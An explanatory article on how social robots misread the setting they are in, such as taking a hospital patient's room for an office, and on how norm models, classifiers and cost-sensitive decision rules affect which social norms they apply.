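# When a robot misreads the social setting it is in

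## How a robot gets from a scene to a set of norms

Robots that work among people, such as hospital delivery robots and household assistants, have to follow social rules as well as steer around furniture. These rules change with the situation. For example, a voice that suits a kitchen is too loud for a library. A robot therefore has to work out what situation it is in before it can behave properly, and it can get this wrong. When it is unsure, it can act on the most likely interpretation, act cautiously, or ask someone.

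Suppose a delivery robot carrying a packet of medication stops at an open door in a hospital. Its camera picks up a desk, a chair and a computer screen, but a curtain hides the bed, so the robot classifies the room as an office. Its office rules let it go straight through an open door and state its business at normal volume, so it enters and reads out the name on the packet and the drug inside. The patient behind the curtain wakes up, and a visitor learns what the patient is taking. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) outlines a nurse-assistant robot with two rules that would have helped here, which are to be quiet in a patient's room and to announce itself when it delivers medication. The delivery robot may well have had both rules in memory, but it looked up the office rules because it had misclassified the room.

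A *setting* is the kind of social situation a robot is in, made up of the place, the people and their roles, and what is going on. The technical literature mostly calls this "context". Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, also count the time of day, the type of event and the robot's own role. A *norm* is a shared expectation that an action is required, forbidden or permitted in a setting. For Malle, Bello and Scheutz, enough people must both follow the norm and demand it of each other. Queuing for coffee is therefore a norm, but putting milk in it is a preference, because many people do it and nobody insists on it. A *norm set* is all the norms a robot applies once it has taken itself to be in a given setting. A *misreading* is taking one setting for another, or missing a feature that changes which norms apply, so a robot can identify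 the room correctly and still misread who is in it.

### What people do

People, too, seem to pick up norms from cues around them. Malle, Bello and Scheutz cite experiments in which litter on the floor brings to mind the norm against littering, and seeing a library brings to mind the norm of silence. In the library experiment, from *The Silence of the Library*, Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003) showed 69 students a picture of a library or an empty railway platform, told some of them that they would visit the place afterwards, and had everyone read ten words aloud into a microphone. Students who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.16 decibels on average, against 84.48 for those who expected to visit the station. Students who saw the library but expected no visit spoke at 84.62, so the picture alone did not make them quieter.

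The 1.3-decibel gap comes from one laboratory, and this line of research has replicated poorly. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of experiments in which an incidental cue is supposed to shift behaviour. Independent teams ran 52 of them, and none found a significant effect in the original direction. The littering result has fared somewhat better. FORRT's replication record for *A focus theory of normative conduct* lists one replication, in which people again littered less in clean surroundings, although the effect of a single piece of litter was contrary to the original finding. Robot designers can borrow the idea that cues activate norms, but it is not settled psychology.

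There is better evidence that people tie particular norms to particular settings. Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes and asked what one is supposed to do there (prescriptions) or not allowed to do (prohibitions). They kept the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight scenes. Seventy of the 80 prescriptions appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. The scenes included a beach, a cave and a boardroom, which are easier to tell apart than an office and a patient's room, so similar settings probably share more norms than these scenes did. In a follow-up, people asked to judge prescriptions taken from other scenes accepted about half of them. Still, because the scenes shared more prohibitions than prescriptions, a robot with the wrong norm set will probably keep some of the right prohibitions and is more likely to leave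 out things it ought to do, as the delivery robot left out announcing itself.

### From camera image to plan

In the classic design, a robot senses its surroundings, labels the setting, retrieves the norms for that setting and plans what to do. A classifier produces the label from camera images and information the robot already has on record, such as its current task. Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose starting with about a dozen broad settings, such as a hallway, a nurses' break room and a patient's room, and having a neural network choose among them from photos or video. Finer features would then distinguish a patient who is alone from one who has a doctor or a visitor in the room.

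Once the robot has labeled the scene, it looks up the norms for that label. Each norm has a strength, from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. The planner then searches for a way to do the task that keeps the total penalty low, counting both broken prohibitions and skipped prescriptions. Speed is also treated as a norm. In the paper's example, "Be efficient" is a mild prescription with a strength of 0.3.

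A wrong label does so much damage because this design treats any action missing from a setting's norm set as irrelevant there. At the hospital door, the planner never weighs "announce yourself" against speed, because that rule isn't on the office list. Skipping the announcement carries no penalty, so a mild preference for efficiency is enough to send the robot straight in. The robot also won't notice the violation afterwards if it checks its conduct against the same list.

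Malle, Rosen and colleagues had not yet tested the full model, but they anticipate that a robot may misidentify its setting. They put this first among the mistakes they expect from a robot in training, ahead of an incomplete norm set and a norm with the wrong strength. The simplest version of their training exercise avoids the problem by having a human teacher tell the robot where it is.

### Doubt about the norm, doubt about the setting

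Norms can be uncertain even when the setting is plain. People disagree, for instance, about whether one may talk in a library. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, write a norm in a form that leaves room for this:

$$\mathbb{D}_C^{[\alpha,\beta]}\,A$$

Here C is the setting, A is the action, and D is one of three operators: obligatory (O), forbidden (F) or permitted (P). The interval [α, β] comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that allows some of it to remain undecided. α is the share of the evidence that supports the norm, and β is one minus the share against it. The difference between them is the undecided share.

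In the library example, "being quiet is obligatory" gets [0.9, 1], which means the evidence for it is strong and there is none against it. "Talking is forbidden" gets [0.3, 0.6], which means 0.3 of the evidence favours the ban, 0.4 goes against it, and 0.3 favours neither side. A robot with no evidence would assign [0, 1].

These numbers are all conditional on C. The interval [0.9, 1] expresses how sure the robot is that libraries require quiet, and it stays the same however sure the robot is that it is in a library. Suppose the classifier at the hospital door gives "office" 55 per cent and "patient's room" 45 per cent (invented figures). If it passes on only the more likely label, the planner receives a set of office norms and no information about the 45 per cent chance that the robot is entering a patient's room. To preserve that information, the robot would have to keep a probability for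 each setting alongside the norms.

Doubt about the setting can make a robot overconfident about a norm. Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that learn what is permitted by observation as they move from a library into a boardroom. The observations came from a survey in which 42 per cent of people said that talking was permitted in the library and everyone said it was permitted in the boardroom. One agent always knew which room it was in, and its final interval for talking in the library was [0.27, 0.64], which contains the true value of 0.42. The other was unsure near the threshold, so it counted what it observed there partly towards each room, and its final interval was [0.57, 0.78]. This interval is narrower because it draws on more observations, but some of those belonged to the boardroom and pushed it above the true value. These are single runs of a simulation, but the mechanism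 is simple enough that a real robot learning near a doorway could make the same error, and the interval alone would not reveal it.

### Pepper on campus

*What am I allowed to do here?* (Ayub and Wagner, 2020) describes an early example of a physical robot carrying out most of the steps from scene to norms. The researchers drove Pepper, a humanoid robot, to 10 locations on the Penn State campus in 5 categories: bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen. At each location, Pepper turned its head for 20 seconds to film the surroundings. Software compared the images with clusters of images from earlier locations, then either assigned the place to a known category or marked it as unknown. Pepper said the result aloud, and the experimenter typed in the correct label.

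Five of the locations belonged to a category that was new to Pepper, and it recognised four of them as new. The other five belonged to a category it had already encountered, and it named four of those correctly. Both rates are 80 per cent, but with five trials each, one more error would have lowered either rate to 60 per cent.

Pepper then learned the norms by asking whether particular actions were permitted. It asked at most three yes-or-no questions per location, a limit the researchers set to avoid annoying people, and picked them at random from six actions. The experimenter typed the answers. For a new question, a yes produced the interval [1, 1] and a no produced [0, 0], meaning the action is not permitted. Conflicting answers widened the interval. These can arise even when the label is correct, because two places with the same label can have different norms. The experimenter ruled out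 quiet talk in one library and allowed it in the other, which left the interval at [0, 0.5], still closer to the earlier no.

Part of the table that Pepper learned looks like this:

| Permitted action | Bathroom | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk loudly | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| Talk quietly | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| Listen | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Watch (capture images) | [0, 0] | not asked | [1, 1] |

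Suppose Pepper mistakes a bathroom for a kitchen. Loud talk and camera use then go from forbidden to permitted, each with an interval that expresses complete certainty. Listening is unaffected. If Pepper mistakes the bathroom for an office instead, loud talk stays forbidden, but there is no entry for camera use, so whether Pepper uses the camera depends on how the planner handles a missing entry.

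Ayub and Wagner left acting on the learned norms to future work, so Pepper never chose its behaviour from the table. The experimenter also corrected every label before the questions began, which kept recognition errors out of the norms. A robot working alone would not have those corrections. Like Pepper, it would also have to film a bathroom to recognise it as one, even though filming is forbidden there.

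### Robots that never name the setting

Many newer systems replace the middle of this chain with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to control a simulated household robot. The model receives a panoramic view from the robot, the time, what the robot is holding, and what the residents have just said. It outputs commands such as speak, move to a person, knock on a door or pick up an object. Software carries these out, the residents react, and the cycle repeats.

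LUDIUS tells the model which room it is in and what the house rules are, but these are only part of the setting. In one episode, a resident mentions that a blue cup contains wine, and a young child later asks for some, thinking it is juice. The room label doesn't help here, so the model has to connect the child, the cup and the earlier remark. It passes only if it moves the cup out of reach.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the model no label for the setting. The planner receives a first-person image, a second version with the objects marked, a goal and a list of available actions, and returns a sequence of actions. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) raised a similar possibility, in which single features, such as someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, trigger their own norms without the agent deciding which setting it is in. Such an agent depends on the right features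 appearing together. If a curtain hides the bed, the agent won't apply the norms that go with the bed.

A misreading in a system of this kind can be implicit. Similarly, according to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), people can state their explicit norms, but implicit norms sit in the connection strengths of the brain's networks and can steer an action without the person noticing. Implicit misreadings are hard to diagnose in a vision-language model. Suppose a plan takes the robot through someone's private room, breaking an unstated norm of the sort that current planners often break. The model may have classified the room as a passage, or it may have classified it correctly and still planned a route through it, and the list of actions would be the same in both cases. Pepper spoke its label aloud, so the experimenter could correct a wrong one. A designer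 can prompt a vision-language model to name the setting before it plans, which gives a person something to correct, but nothing in the interface guarantees that the plan depends on the name.

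## How a robot can misread a setting

A wrong label does harm only by leading the robot to follow the wrong norms. In the earlier example, a delivery robot mistakes a patient's room for an office. The table below lists six things it might do there, with the status of each in both settings. The entries are illustrative, since every hospital has its own rules.

| Action | Patient's room | Office | Effect of using the office norms in a patient's room |
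|---|---|---|---|
| Speak at normal volume | forbidden | permitted | prohibition dropped |
| Read out the label on a packet | forbidden | permitted | prohibition dropped |
| Announce itself before a delivery | required | permitted | duty dropped |
| Go in when nobody answers a knock | permitted | forbidden | needless restriction added |
| Stop in the doorway | forbidden | forbidden | none |
| Wait beside the door for a signature | permitted | permitted | none |

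A robot that misreads its setting may miss a prohibition and do something it shouldn't, such as wake the patient, or miss a duty and leave something out, such as the announcement. It may also follow a needless restriction and fail to do something it was free to do. For example, a robot is allowed to enter a patient's room when nobody answers its knock, because the patient may be asleep or too weak to respond, but it isn't allowed to enter an office when nobody answers. If it applies the office norms to the patient's room, it waits outside and the medication arrives late.

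People nearby will hear a robot that talks too loudly, but they are less likely to notice when it fails to make an announcement or waits out of sight in the corridor. Staff complaints therefore probably overstate the share of errors in which a robot fails to apply a prohibition.

The last two rows are the same under either norm set. If the robot's only job is to wait beside the door for a signature, it can misread the setting completely and still do nothing wrong. A classifier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to harm unless one also knows which actions the task requires.

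The opposite mistake, taking an office for a patient's room, is mostly harmless. The robot whispers to office staff, won't read a label aloud, and announces itself to people who don't need it to. But it also enters the office when nobody answers its knock, which the office norms prohibit, so neither set of norms is stricter in every row.

### Seven kinds of misreading

A curtain across a bed is one of several things that can lead a robot to apply the wrong norms. The examples in this table are invented, but most have a counterpart in the research below.

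| Misreading | Example and cause | What the robot does | Cue that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known setting taken for another | A curtain hides the bed, so a patient's room looks like an office | Reads out the name of a drug | The room number on the hospital's floor plan |
| Unfamiliar setting forced into a known category | The robot's list has no chapel, so the classifier picks "waiting room" | Announces a delivery during prayers | A poor match with every setting on the list |
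| Right room, wrong event | The classifier goes by the furniture in an office, where a doctor is telling a man that his wife has died | Comes in with a parcel | A closed door, crying, a calendar entry |
| Category too coarse | One label covers all patients' rooms, including isolation rooms | Goes in on a minor errand | A warning sign and a rack of gowns outside |
| Lag or flicker | A meeting starts while the robot is cleaning, and the label changes late or switches back and forth | Keeps vacuuming, or stops and starts | People sitting down and one of them beginning to speak |
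| Two settings in one room | A patient lies on a trolley in a corridor, and the robot keeps one label per space | Passes close by, talking | Staff gathered around the trolley |
| Right setting, wrong roles | A visitor stands where the nurse usually stands | Hands over the medication | No staff badge |

### Missing evidence and missing categories

Robots confuse two known settings when something hides or alters the features that tell them apart. *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (2025) describes how alarms, conversation and tightly packed equipment make it hard for a robot to hear and see in an emergency room. The appearance of a place can also change. *Predicting the Change* (2013) tested FAB-MAP, a place-recognition program, on images of the same places in summer and winter. At best, it found 2.5 per cent of the matches, and only 8 per cent of the matches it proposed were right. The program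 is old and looked for particular places rather than kinds of setting, so the result is only an analogy, but a lecture hall laid out for a banquet poses a similar problem.

An unfamiliar setting is harder, because the right answer isn't on the list. Many classifiers convert a raw score $z_k$ for each known setting into a probability with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

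Suppose a classifier scores a chapel 2 for "waiting room", 0 for "office" and −1 for "patient's room", and so gives "waiting room" 84 per cent. If all three scores were 10 points lower, it would still give 84 per cent, because only the differences between the scores count. A high percentage can mean that the chapel resembles a waiting room, or just that it resembles the other settings even less. A classifier with an "unknown" option, like the one on the Pepper robot, can answer "unknown" instead.

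A robot can also choose a correct category that is too broad to be useful. Matsumoto and Riek (2024), in *Telepresence Robots for Dynamic, Safety-Critical Environments*, point out that emergency departments differ considerably in their patients, space and noise, so "emergency department" may be too broad for a single set of norms. "Patient's room" may be too broad as well. In interviews for a Binghamton University robot project, nurses wanted help with isolation rooms, for instance by reducing unnecessary entries. A robot with one label for all patients' rooms can't store a norm that applies only to isolation rooms.

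### One robot, two kinds of ward

The best-known field study of a robot with overly coarse norms is Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008). *Robots in organizations* used ethnographic data to compare how a hospital's medical units and post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, responded to the same autonomous delivery robot. The post-partum units made it part of their work and social life. In the medical units, the robot disrupted work and staff resisted it. People there had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Heavy traffic and clutter in its path also caused breakdowns.

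The robot was a TUG, a box-like machine from Aethon that carried drugs between wards and announced its arrival aloud. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes a post-natal worker who called it "my buddy". On the oncology ward, a member of the nursing staff recalled snapping at it, "Can't you see I'm on the phone?", and threatening to kick it in the camera. Some staff did kick it. Forlizzi similarly told Scienceline in *Artificial (emotional) intelligence* (2013) that caregivers on a cancer ward kicked and cursed at a transport robot that was decorated and serenaded on the maternity ward.

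TUG had no categories for wards, so its mistake in the oncology ward was not a misclassification. It behaved the same way everywhere, which according to Mutlu happened to suit the relaxed post-natal ward. A separate label for oncology would have helped only partly, because the nurse on the phone objected to an announcement at that moment, and the same announcement might have been fine five minutes later. The robot would have had to recognise what was happening as well as which ward it was in.

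The robot's bad manners explain only part of the resentment. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, notes that critical situations were rarer on the post-natal unit and that a maintenance worker was always there to load linen onto the robot. Even with perfect timing, the robot would have been more work for the medical units. An ethnography of one hospital can't show how much of the anger each cause produced, but it does show that staff on one ward can accept behaviour that staff on another ward in the same hospital resent.

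By early 2010, Aethon was using the findings to improve the robot's design, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010). The underlying gap extended beyond TUG. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* describes hospital delivery robots that navigate reliably and avoid obstacles but do not understand patients' status and needs, so a nurse has to assign and schedule their tasks. Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) still find robots in nursing best suited to auxiliary and background roles.

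### The right room at the wrong moment

The same room can hold very different events. When a doctor tells a man in an office that his wife has died, the desk and the screen look as they do on any other day. A robot that classifies rooms by their furniture will identify the office correctly and still interrupt the conversation to deliver a parcel. Sounds also depend on their setting. *The Social Co-Robotics Problem Space* (Riek, 2013) gives the example of a scream, which means one thing from a person alone at home and another at a sporting event.

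Hospitals have many bad times for a robot to interrupt. Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) report that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as every six minutes, which raises the risk of errors. A robot that could recognise urgent care would at least avoid interrupting it.

Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*, built a system for this called SafeDQN. It rests on two observations about patients with high acuity, meaning those who are severely ill: more staff attend to them, and the staff move faster. From video of a team at work, the system computes an acuity score:

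$$AS = v \cdot \frac{|P|}{1+|T|}$$

Here v is the average speed of movement in the video, |P| is the largest number of people in view, and |T| is the number of patients under treatment in the department. If four people are working on a patient and v is 0.5, the score is 0.4 when the department has four patients but 0.2 when it has nine, although the team is doing the same thing. Taylor and colleagues say the threshold for "high acuity" needs tuning to how often a department sees such patients.

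The robot then learns by trial and error to deliver supplies across a simulated floor plan. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 0.04 for an ordinary step, and loses 0.30 for a step into the area of a high-acuity patient. It therefore scores higher by avoiding that patient if the detour adds no more than about six steps, and by going straight past the team if the detour is longer.

Taylor and colleagues compared SafeDQN with two standard shortest-path planners, A* and Dijkstra, which had no information about acuity. Across all four maps, SafeDQN ran into high-acuity areas significantly less often. The clearest gain came on one map when the system measured motion by tracking points in the video. There, SafeDQN averaged 0.3 penalties for running into high-acuity areas, compared with 1.0 for A* and 1.5 for Dijkstra. Elsewhere, all three planners averaged 0.3 or fewer, so there was little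 room to improve.

A bigger problem is how the researchers decided which patients were severely ill. They cut 689 clips from online videos, including hospital television series, and labelled 139 as high-acuity and 550 as low-acuity based on how many people a detector found in each clip, without using any clinician's judgement. The simulation therefore shows that a robot can learn to steer around crowded teams, but not that those teams have the sickest patients.

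Data from intensive care suggest that a head count alone is a weak cue. *Leveraging Computer Vision in the Intensive Care Unit (ICU) for Examining Visitation* (2024) found an average of 1.68 people in the rooms of unstable patients and 1.52 in those of stable patients. Time of day matters more, since stable patients had more people in the room by day (1.64) than unstable patients had at night (1.50). An emergency department works differently, and these figures are averages over long periods, not counts during a crisis, so speed of movement may still add something useful. But Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a group of staff may just be talking.

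The acuity score also covers only one kind of bad time to interrupt. A doctor and a widower who sit talking in an office hardly move, so the score is close to zero. A robot that relied on it would treat the conversation as a good time to come in.

In *WSM-Aware HRI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot told to "Enter the room and talk to them" when there was a "Do Not Disturb" sign outside. The robot could reach the room without touching anything and succeed by any measure of navigation, yet still violate the occupant's privacy. Their system uses a language model to list the assumptions behind the instruction, in this case that a visit is welcome, and then checks them against sensors, connected devices and records. In all five trials with the sign, the robot asked permission or stayed out, as the researchers intended.

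In a separate test without a physical robot, Zhang and colleagues gave the language model a written summary of the scene. The model detected the problem in all 10 trials when the summary included data from a smart door sign, a smart lock and a calendar, and in none when they deleted those data. The second result is not surprising, because the deleted facts were what made the visit unwelcome. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models, but a stronger model couldn't read a sign that is missing from its input either. It could, however, detect that it had no information about whether the occupant wanted visitors, and check.

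### Settings that change or overlap

A correct label can go out of date as the robot moves. If a robot travels at half a metre per second and takes four seconds after entering a patient's room to replace the label "corridor" with "patient's room", it will be two metres inside, still talking at corridor volume, before it follows the new norms. If it relabels with every camera frame instead, it may switch back and forth on the threshold, where it sees both spaces, causing it to stop and start or lower its voice mid-sentence. Smoothing the labels reduces this switching but increases the delay.

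*Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) simulates an emergency in an intensive care unit. A robot is on its way to a goal when a member of staff calls for help with a patient, and others run to the bed, across the robot's path. The robot never collided with anyone in these runs. This isn't evidence that it recognised an emergency, because a planner that only predicts where people are going and keeps clear of them could do just as well. A better test would be to park the robot where staff needed to put their equipment. Nobody would be running at it, so it would have no reason to move unless it had recognised that the situation had changed.

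Two settings can also share one space. Staff told Taylor and colleagues that they sometimes treat patients in the hallways when the rooms are full. A robot should keep moving in a hallway but be quiet and keep its distance near a patient, and no single label for the hallway covers both norms. SafeDQN avoids this problem by tying its score to each patient's position instead of to the room, so a patient on a trolley in the corridor still has a penalty zone.

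The right size for such a zone depends on what the robot is doing. A robot can stay well clear of the trolley and still wake the patient with its noise, so it has to be quiet over a larger area than the one it has to stay out of. Its camera may reach even further than its noise. A map with one boundary per setting will therefore get at least one of these areas wrong.

Pavement robots offer an outdoor analogy. A student in a wheelchair at the University of Pittsburgh said that a Starship food-delivery robot had trapped her in a kerb ramp, and the university paused its tests, as FreightWaves reported in *Socializing the autonomous robot*. The robots apparently waited in the ramp to cross the street, but the student needed it to get onto the pavement. A robot could identify the ramp correctly and still miss that second use.

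### The people in the room

A robot can recognise the room and the event but still mistake people's roles. Whether it may discuss a dose depends on whether it is talking to a nurse, the patient or the patient's neighbour, who may all be standing in the same place and asking the same question. Clothes and position are weak evidence of a person's role, and staff records and badges are better if the robot has access to them.

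Zhang and colleagues tested a case in which a doctor says "Continue treatment" and the patient says "Stop now." The language model identified the conflict in 9 out of 10 trials when the written summary included data from a healthcare platform and an identity-verification system, but in only 4 out of 10 without these data. The wording alone sometimes suggested a disagreement, but the model lacked reliable information about each person's role. If it mistakes the patient for a visitor, it interprets "Stop now" as a bystander's opinion rather than a refusal of treatment, and the robot may continue.

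### Failures that are not misreadings

A robot can behave badly in a setting it has read correctly. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 physical trials across ten scenarios, and six of the trials did not produce the expected response. In some of these, the system identified the type of problem correctly but proposed a plausible but incomplete remedy. Better recognition wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in how the system acts on what it has recognized. The same is true of a planner that includes "be quiet" among its norms but gives speed so much weight that it breaks the norm anyway.

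Norms can also conflict even when the robot has identified the setting correctly. The nurse-assistant robot from the previous section can't both keep quiet and announce its delivery when the patient is asleep. People's demands can conflict too. In another of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a parent tells the robot to turn off the television and a child tells it to leave the television on. The robot handled this as intended in three out of five trials, and did no better in the dispute between doctor and patient. A mistake about people's roles can make such a conflict harder to settle, but the conflict would exist even if the robot knew everyone's role.

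Mechanical and control failures are a separate category. Scienceline describes RobCab, a robot that carried blood samples in a Swedish orthopaedic ward. It had sensors to detect people in its path, but it reacted so slowly that people weren't sure whether it would move away, and they began keeping well away from it. Someone who has just had surgery may find this as alarming as a robot that mistakes the ward for a warehouse, but the remedy is to make the robot respond faster. Zhang and colleagues likewise leave hardware faults and unstable controllers out of their scheme, unless the fault affects the robot's ability to check the assumptions behind an instruction. A dirty camera lens, for instance, can cause a misreading.

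These failures can look identical from the outside. A robot can wake a patient because it misidentified the room, ignored the right norm or has a broken volume control. One way to tell the causes apart is to run the task again after giving the robot the true setting, including the people and the event. If it now behaves properly, the original fault was probably a misreading. If it still reads out the drug's name when its input includes "patient's room, visitor present", the fault is more likely in its norms, its planner or its hardware. If the robot uses a language model, the test takes several runs with the original input and several with the corrected input, because the model's output can vary between runs.

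## Why the likeliest setting can be the wrong one to act on

A robot at a hospital door has, at best, a probability for each possible setting. Acting on the most probable one, its *best guess*, keeps the number of misreadings as low as possible. But it can still do more harm than another policy would, because treating a patient's room as an office may be far worse than treating an office as a patient's room.

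The table below gives the harm of each behaviour in each possible setting for the delivery robot with its packet of medication. All the numbers are invented. Office behaviour means speaking at normal volume and reading out the name of the drug. Patient-room behaviour means speaking quietly and keeping the name private.

| | The room is a patient's room | The room is an office |
|---|---|---|
| Office behaviour | 20 | 0 |
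| Patient-room behaviour | 0 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the room is a patient's room. The expected cost of a behaviour is its average cost over many doors with the same p. For office behaviour that is 20p, and for patient-room behaviour it is 2(1 − p). The two are equal when

$$20p = 2(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{2}{22} \approx 0.09$$

When p is above this switch point, patient-room behaviour has the lower expected loss. Suppose the classifier puts p at 0.15, which makes "office" by far the more likely setting. Office behaviour then has an expected loss of 3.0 and patient-room behaviour 1.7, so the robot should whisper and not say the drug's name, even though it is probably in an office.

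Of 1,000 such doors, about 150 lead to patients' rooms, so office behaviour at every door does 150 × 20 = 3,000 units of harm. Patient-room behaviour does 850 × 2 = 1,700. The robot that whispers everywhere behaves wrongly at 850 doors instead of 150, but does a little over half the harm. With the 45 per cent chance of a patient's room from the first example, the gap is much wider, with an expected harm per door of 9.0 for office behaviour and 1.1 for patient-room behaviour.

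The switch point depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Here the ratio is 10 to 1, and costs of 200 and 20 would give the same 0.09. At p = 0.15, patient-room behaviour is the better choice whenever waking a patient and disclosing their medication is more than 5.7 times as bad as whispering to an office worker (0.85 divided by 0.15). A hospital therefore only has to be confident that the ratio is at least six, without defending the number 20, and I doubt many hospitals would hesitate over that.

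Machine-learning researchers call this cost-sensitive classification. With more than two settings, the rule is to choose the behaviour a that minimises

$$\sum_s P(s)\,C(a,s)$$

where P(s) is the probability of setting s and C(a,s) is the entry in the cost table. Doctors reason in a similar way when they order a biopsy of a lump that is probably harmless. If both mistakes cost the same, the switch point moves to 0.5 and the rule picks the behaviour that suits the likelier setting. Acting on the best guess is therefore right when the costs are equal, or when the probability is lopsided enough to outweigh the difference between them.

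### A switch point for each action

The table above combines two choices that can be made separately: how loudly to speak and whether to read out the drug's name. Suppose 15 of the 20 comes from disclosing the name and 5 from the noise, while 0.5 of the 2 comes from withholding the name in an office and 1.5 from whispering there.

| Choice | Cost of the office version in a patient's room | Cost of the patient-room version in an office | Switch point |
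|---|---|---|---|
| Read out the name or keep it private | 15 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Speak normally or quietly | 5 | 1.5 | 0.23 |

At p = 0.15, the robot should keep the name private but speak at normal volume. The expected loss is 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 5, or about 1.2, which is lower than for following either norm set in full. This combination belongs to neither set, so a robot that picks one label and follows its whole norm set could never choose it. The calculation assumes that the losses can be added together, which might not be true if, for instance, the noise wakes a patient who then overhears something else.

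### Declining to classify

A classifier can also reject a case, giving no answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases, given that a system can usually make fewer errors by rejecting more. In the model that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces to Chow, rejection has its own penalty, and the system rejects a case whenever every possible answer has a higher expected penalty than rejection does.

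Suppose declining costs the delivery robot 1, on the same invented scale as the first cost table. At p = 0.15, the behaviour with the lower expected cost still costs 1.7, so the robot should decline, as it should for any p between 0.05 and 0.5. A robot that is 94 per cent sure it is in an office should therefore decline, while one that is only 55 per cent sure it is in a patient's room should behave as if it were in one. If declining costs more than about 1.8, the expected cost at the switch point, the robot should never decline.

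The reasoning so far assumes that the estimated probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This method did better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images, which are very different from hospital rooms, but the same problem applies in a hospital. Suppose the robot switches to patient's-room behavior when the probability of a patient's room exceeds 0.09. If the classifier estimates 0.05 when the true probability is 0.15, the robot will wrongly behave as if it were in an office. A hospital could guard against this by requiring more confidence for "office" than for "patient's room".

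A robot that can't tell which setting it is in can't put off the decision the way an image-sorting program can set aside a doubtful image, because the robot is still standing somewhere. Even standing still can break a norm. Under the norms in the earlier table, the robot must not stop in the doorway in either setting. It has to pause or ask someone, but pausing can delay a delivery and asking can interrupt a nurse.

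*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a café robot, a rubbish bin on wheels, that has to work out whether people want its services. The researchers' software has a vision-language model interpret a two-second clip five times. If the interpretations differ too much, the robot keeps "probing", continuing what it was doing in the hope of a clearer reaction. This would keep bothering a customer who wants to be left alone. The researchers ran the software only on recorded encounters, so its decisions did not affect any customers.

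### What makes one mistake worse than another

Telling a visitor the name of a drug gets the largest number in the invented table because the disclosure can't be undone. A robot that whispers in an office by mistake can speak up a moment later.

The sooner the robot will learn which room it is in, the stronger the case for starting with behaviour it can correct. Suppose that ten seconds after entering, it will see past the curtain and know the room for certain. If it starts with patient-room behaviour and finds itself in an office, it has whispered for only ten seconds, and the penalty is perhaps 0.2 instead of 2. If it starts with office behaviour and finds a patient, it has already read out the label, and the penalty is still 20. The switch point therefore drops from 0.09 to 0.2/20.2, or about 0.01.

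People also seem to care whether an action can be undone. In *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), a small humanoid robot told participants to throw three LEGO blocks on the floor. Of the 19 whose reactions were on video, 17 threw them, two bent down and placed them there, and nobody refused. The researchers connect this with an earlier experiment in which people followed a robot's odd requests, such as throwing someone's post in the bin, as long as the action could be undone. Relying on bystanders to stop a robot that has misread its setting would be risky, at least while the damage looks minor.

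Misreading the setting can do more harm when the person affected is vulnerable. Someone recovering from surgery loses more from a broken night than an office worker loses from a loud greeting. The patient is also less able to limit the harm, because they can't tell the robot to be quiet until it has already woken them, whereas an office worker can tell a quiet robot to speak up.

The number of people affected matters more for some actions than for others. One loud announcement in a six-bed bay can wake six patients, so the harm from noise grows roughly with the number of beds. The harm from revealing the name of a patient's drug depends more on who hears it, because one visitor who knows the patient may do more damage with that information than five strangers.

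A robot's mistakes can erode trust over time. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* recounts how the Henn-na Hotel "fired" its robot assistant Churi, which had interrupted guests' conversations and mixed up room-service orders. Each interruption was presumably trivial, but together with the botched orders they led the hotel to stop using the robot. A table that assigns every interruption the same small penalty would miss this cumulative harm, because the twentieth interruption may do more damage than the first.

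### When restraint is the costly mistake

Quiet behaviour has been the safer choice so far, but sometimes it is the more dangerous one. Suppose the robot finds a patient lying very still, who is either asleep or in a medical emergency. Using invented figures again, say that sounding an alarm beside a sleeping patient does 3 units of harm and tiptoeing away from an emergency does 300. The switch point is 3/303, so the robot should sound the alarm if the chance of an emergency is above about 1 per cent.

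Of the alarms the robot raises at exactly the 1 per cent threshold, 99 in 100 will be false, and nurses who have answered dozens of false alarms may come more slowly to a real one. A false alarm then does more harm than disturbing one patient's sleep, so the figure of 3 is too low. If the true figure is 30, the switch point rises to about 9 per cent.

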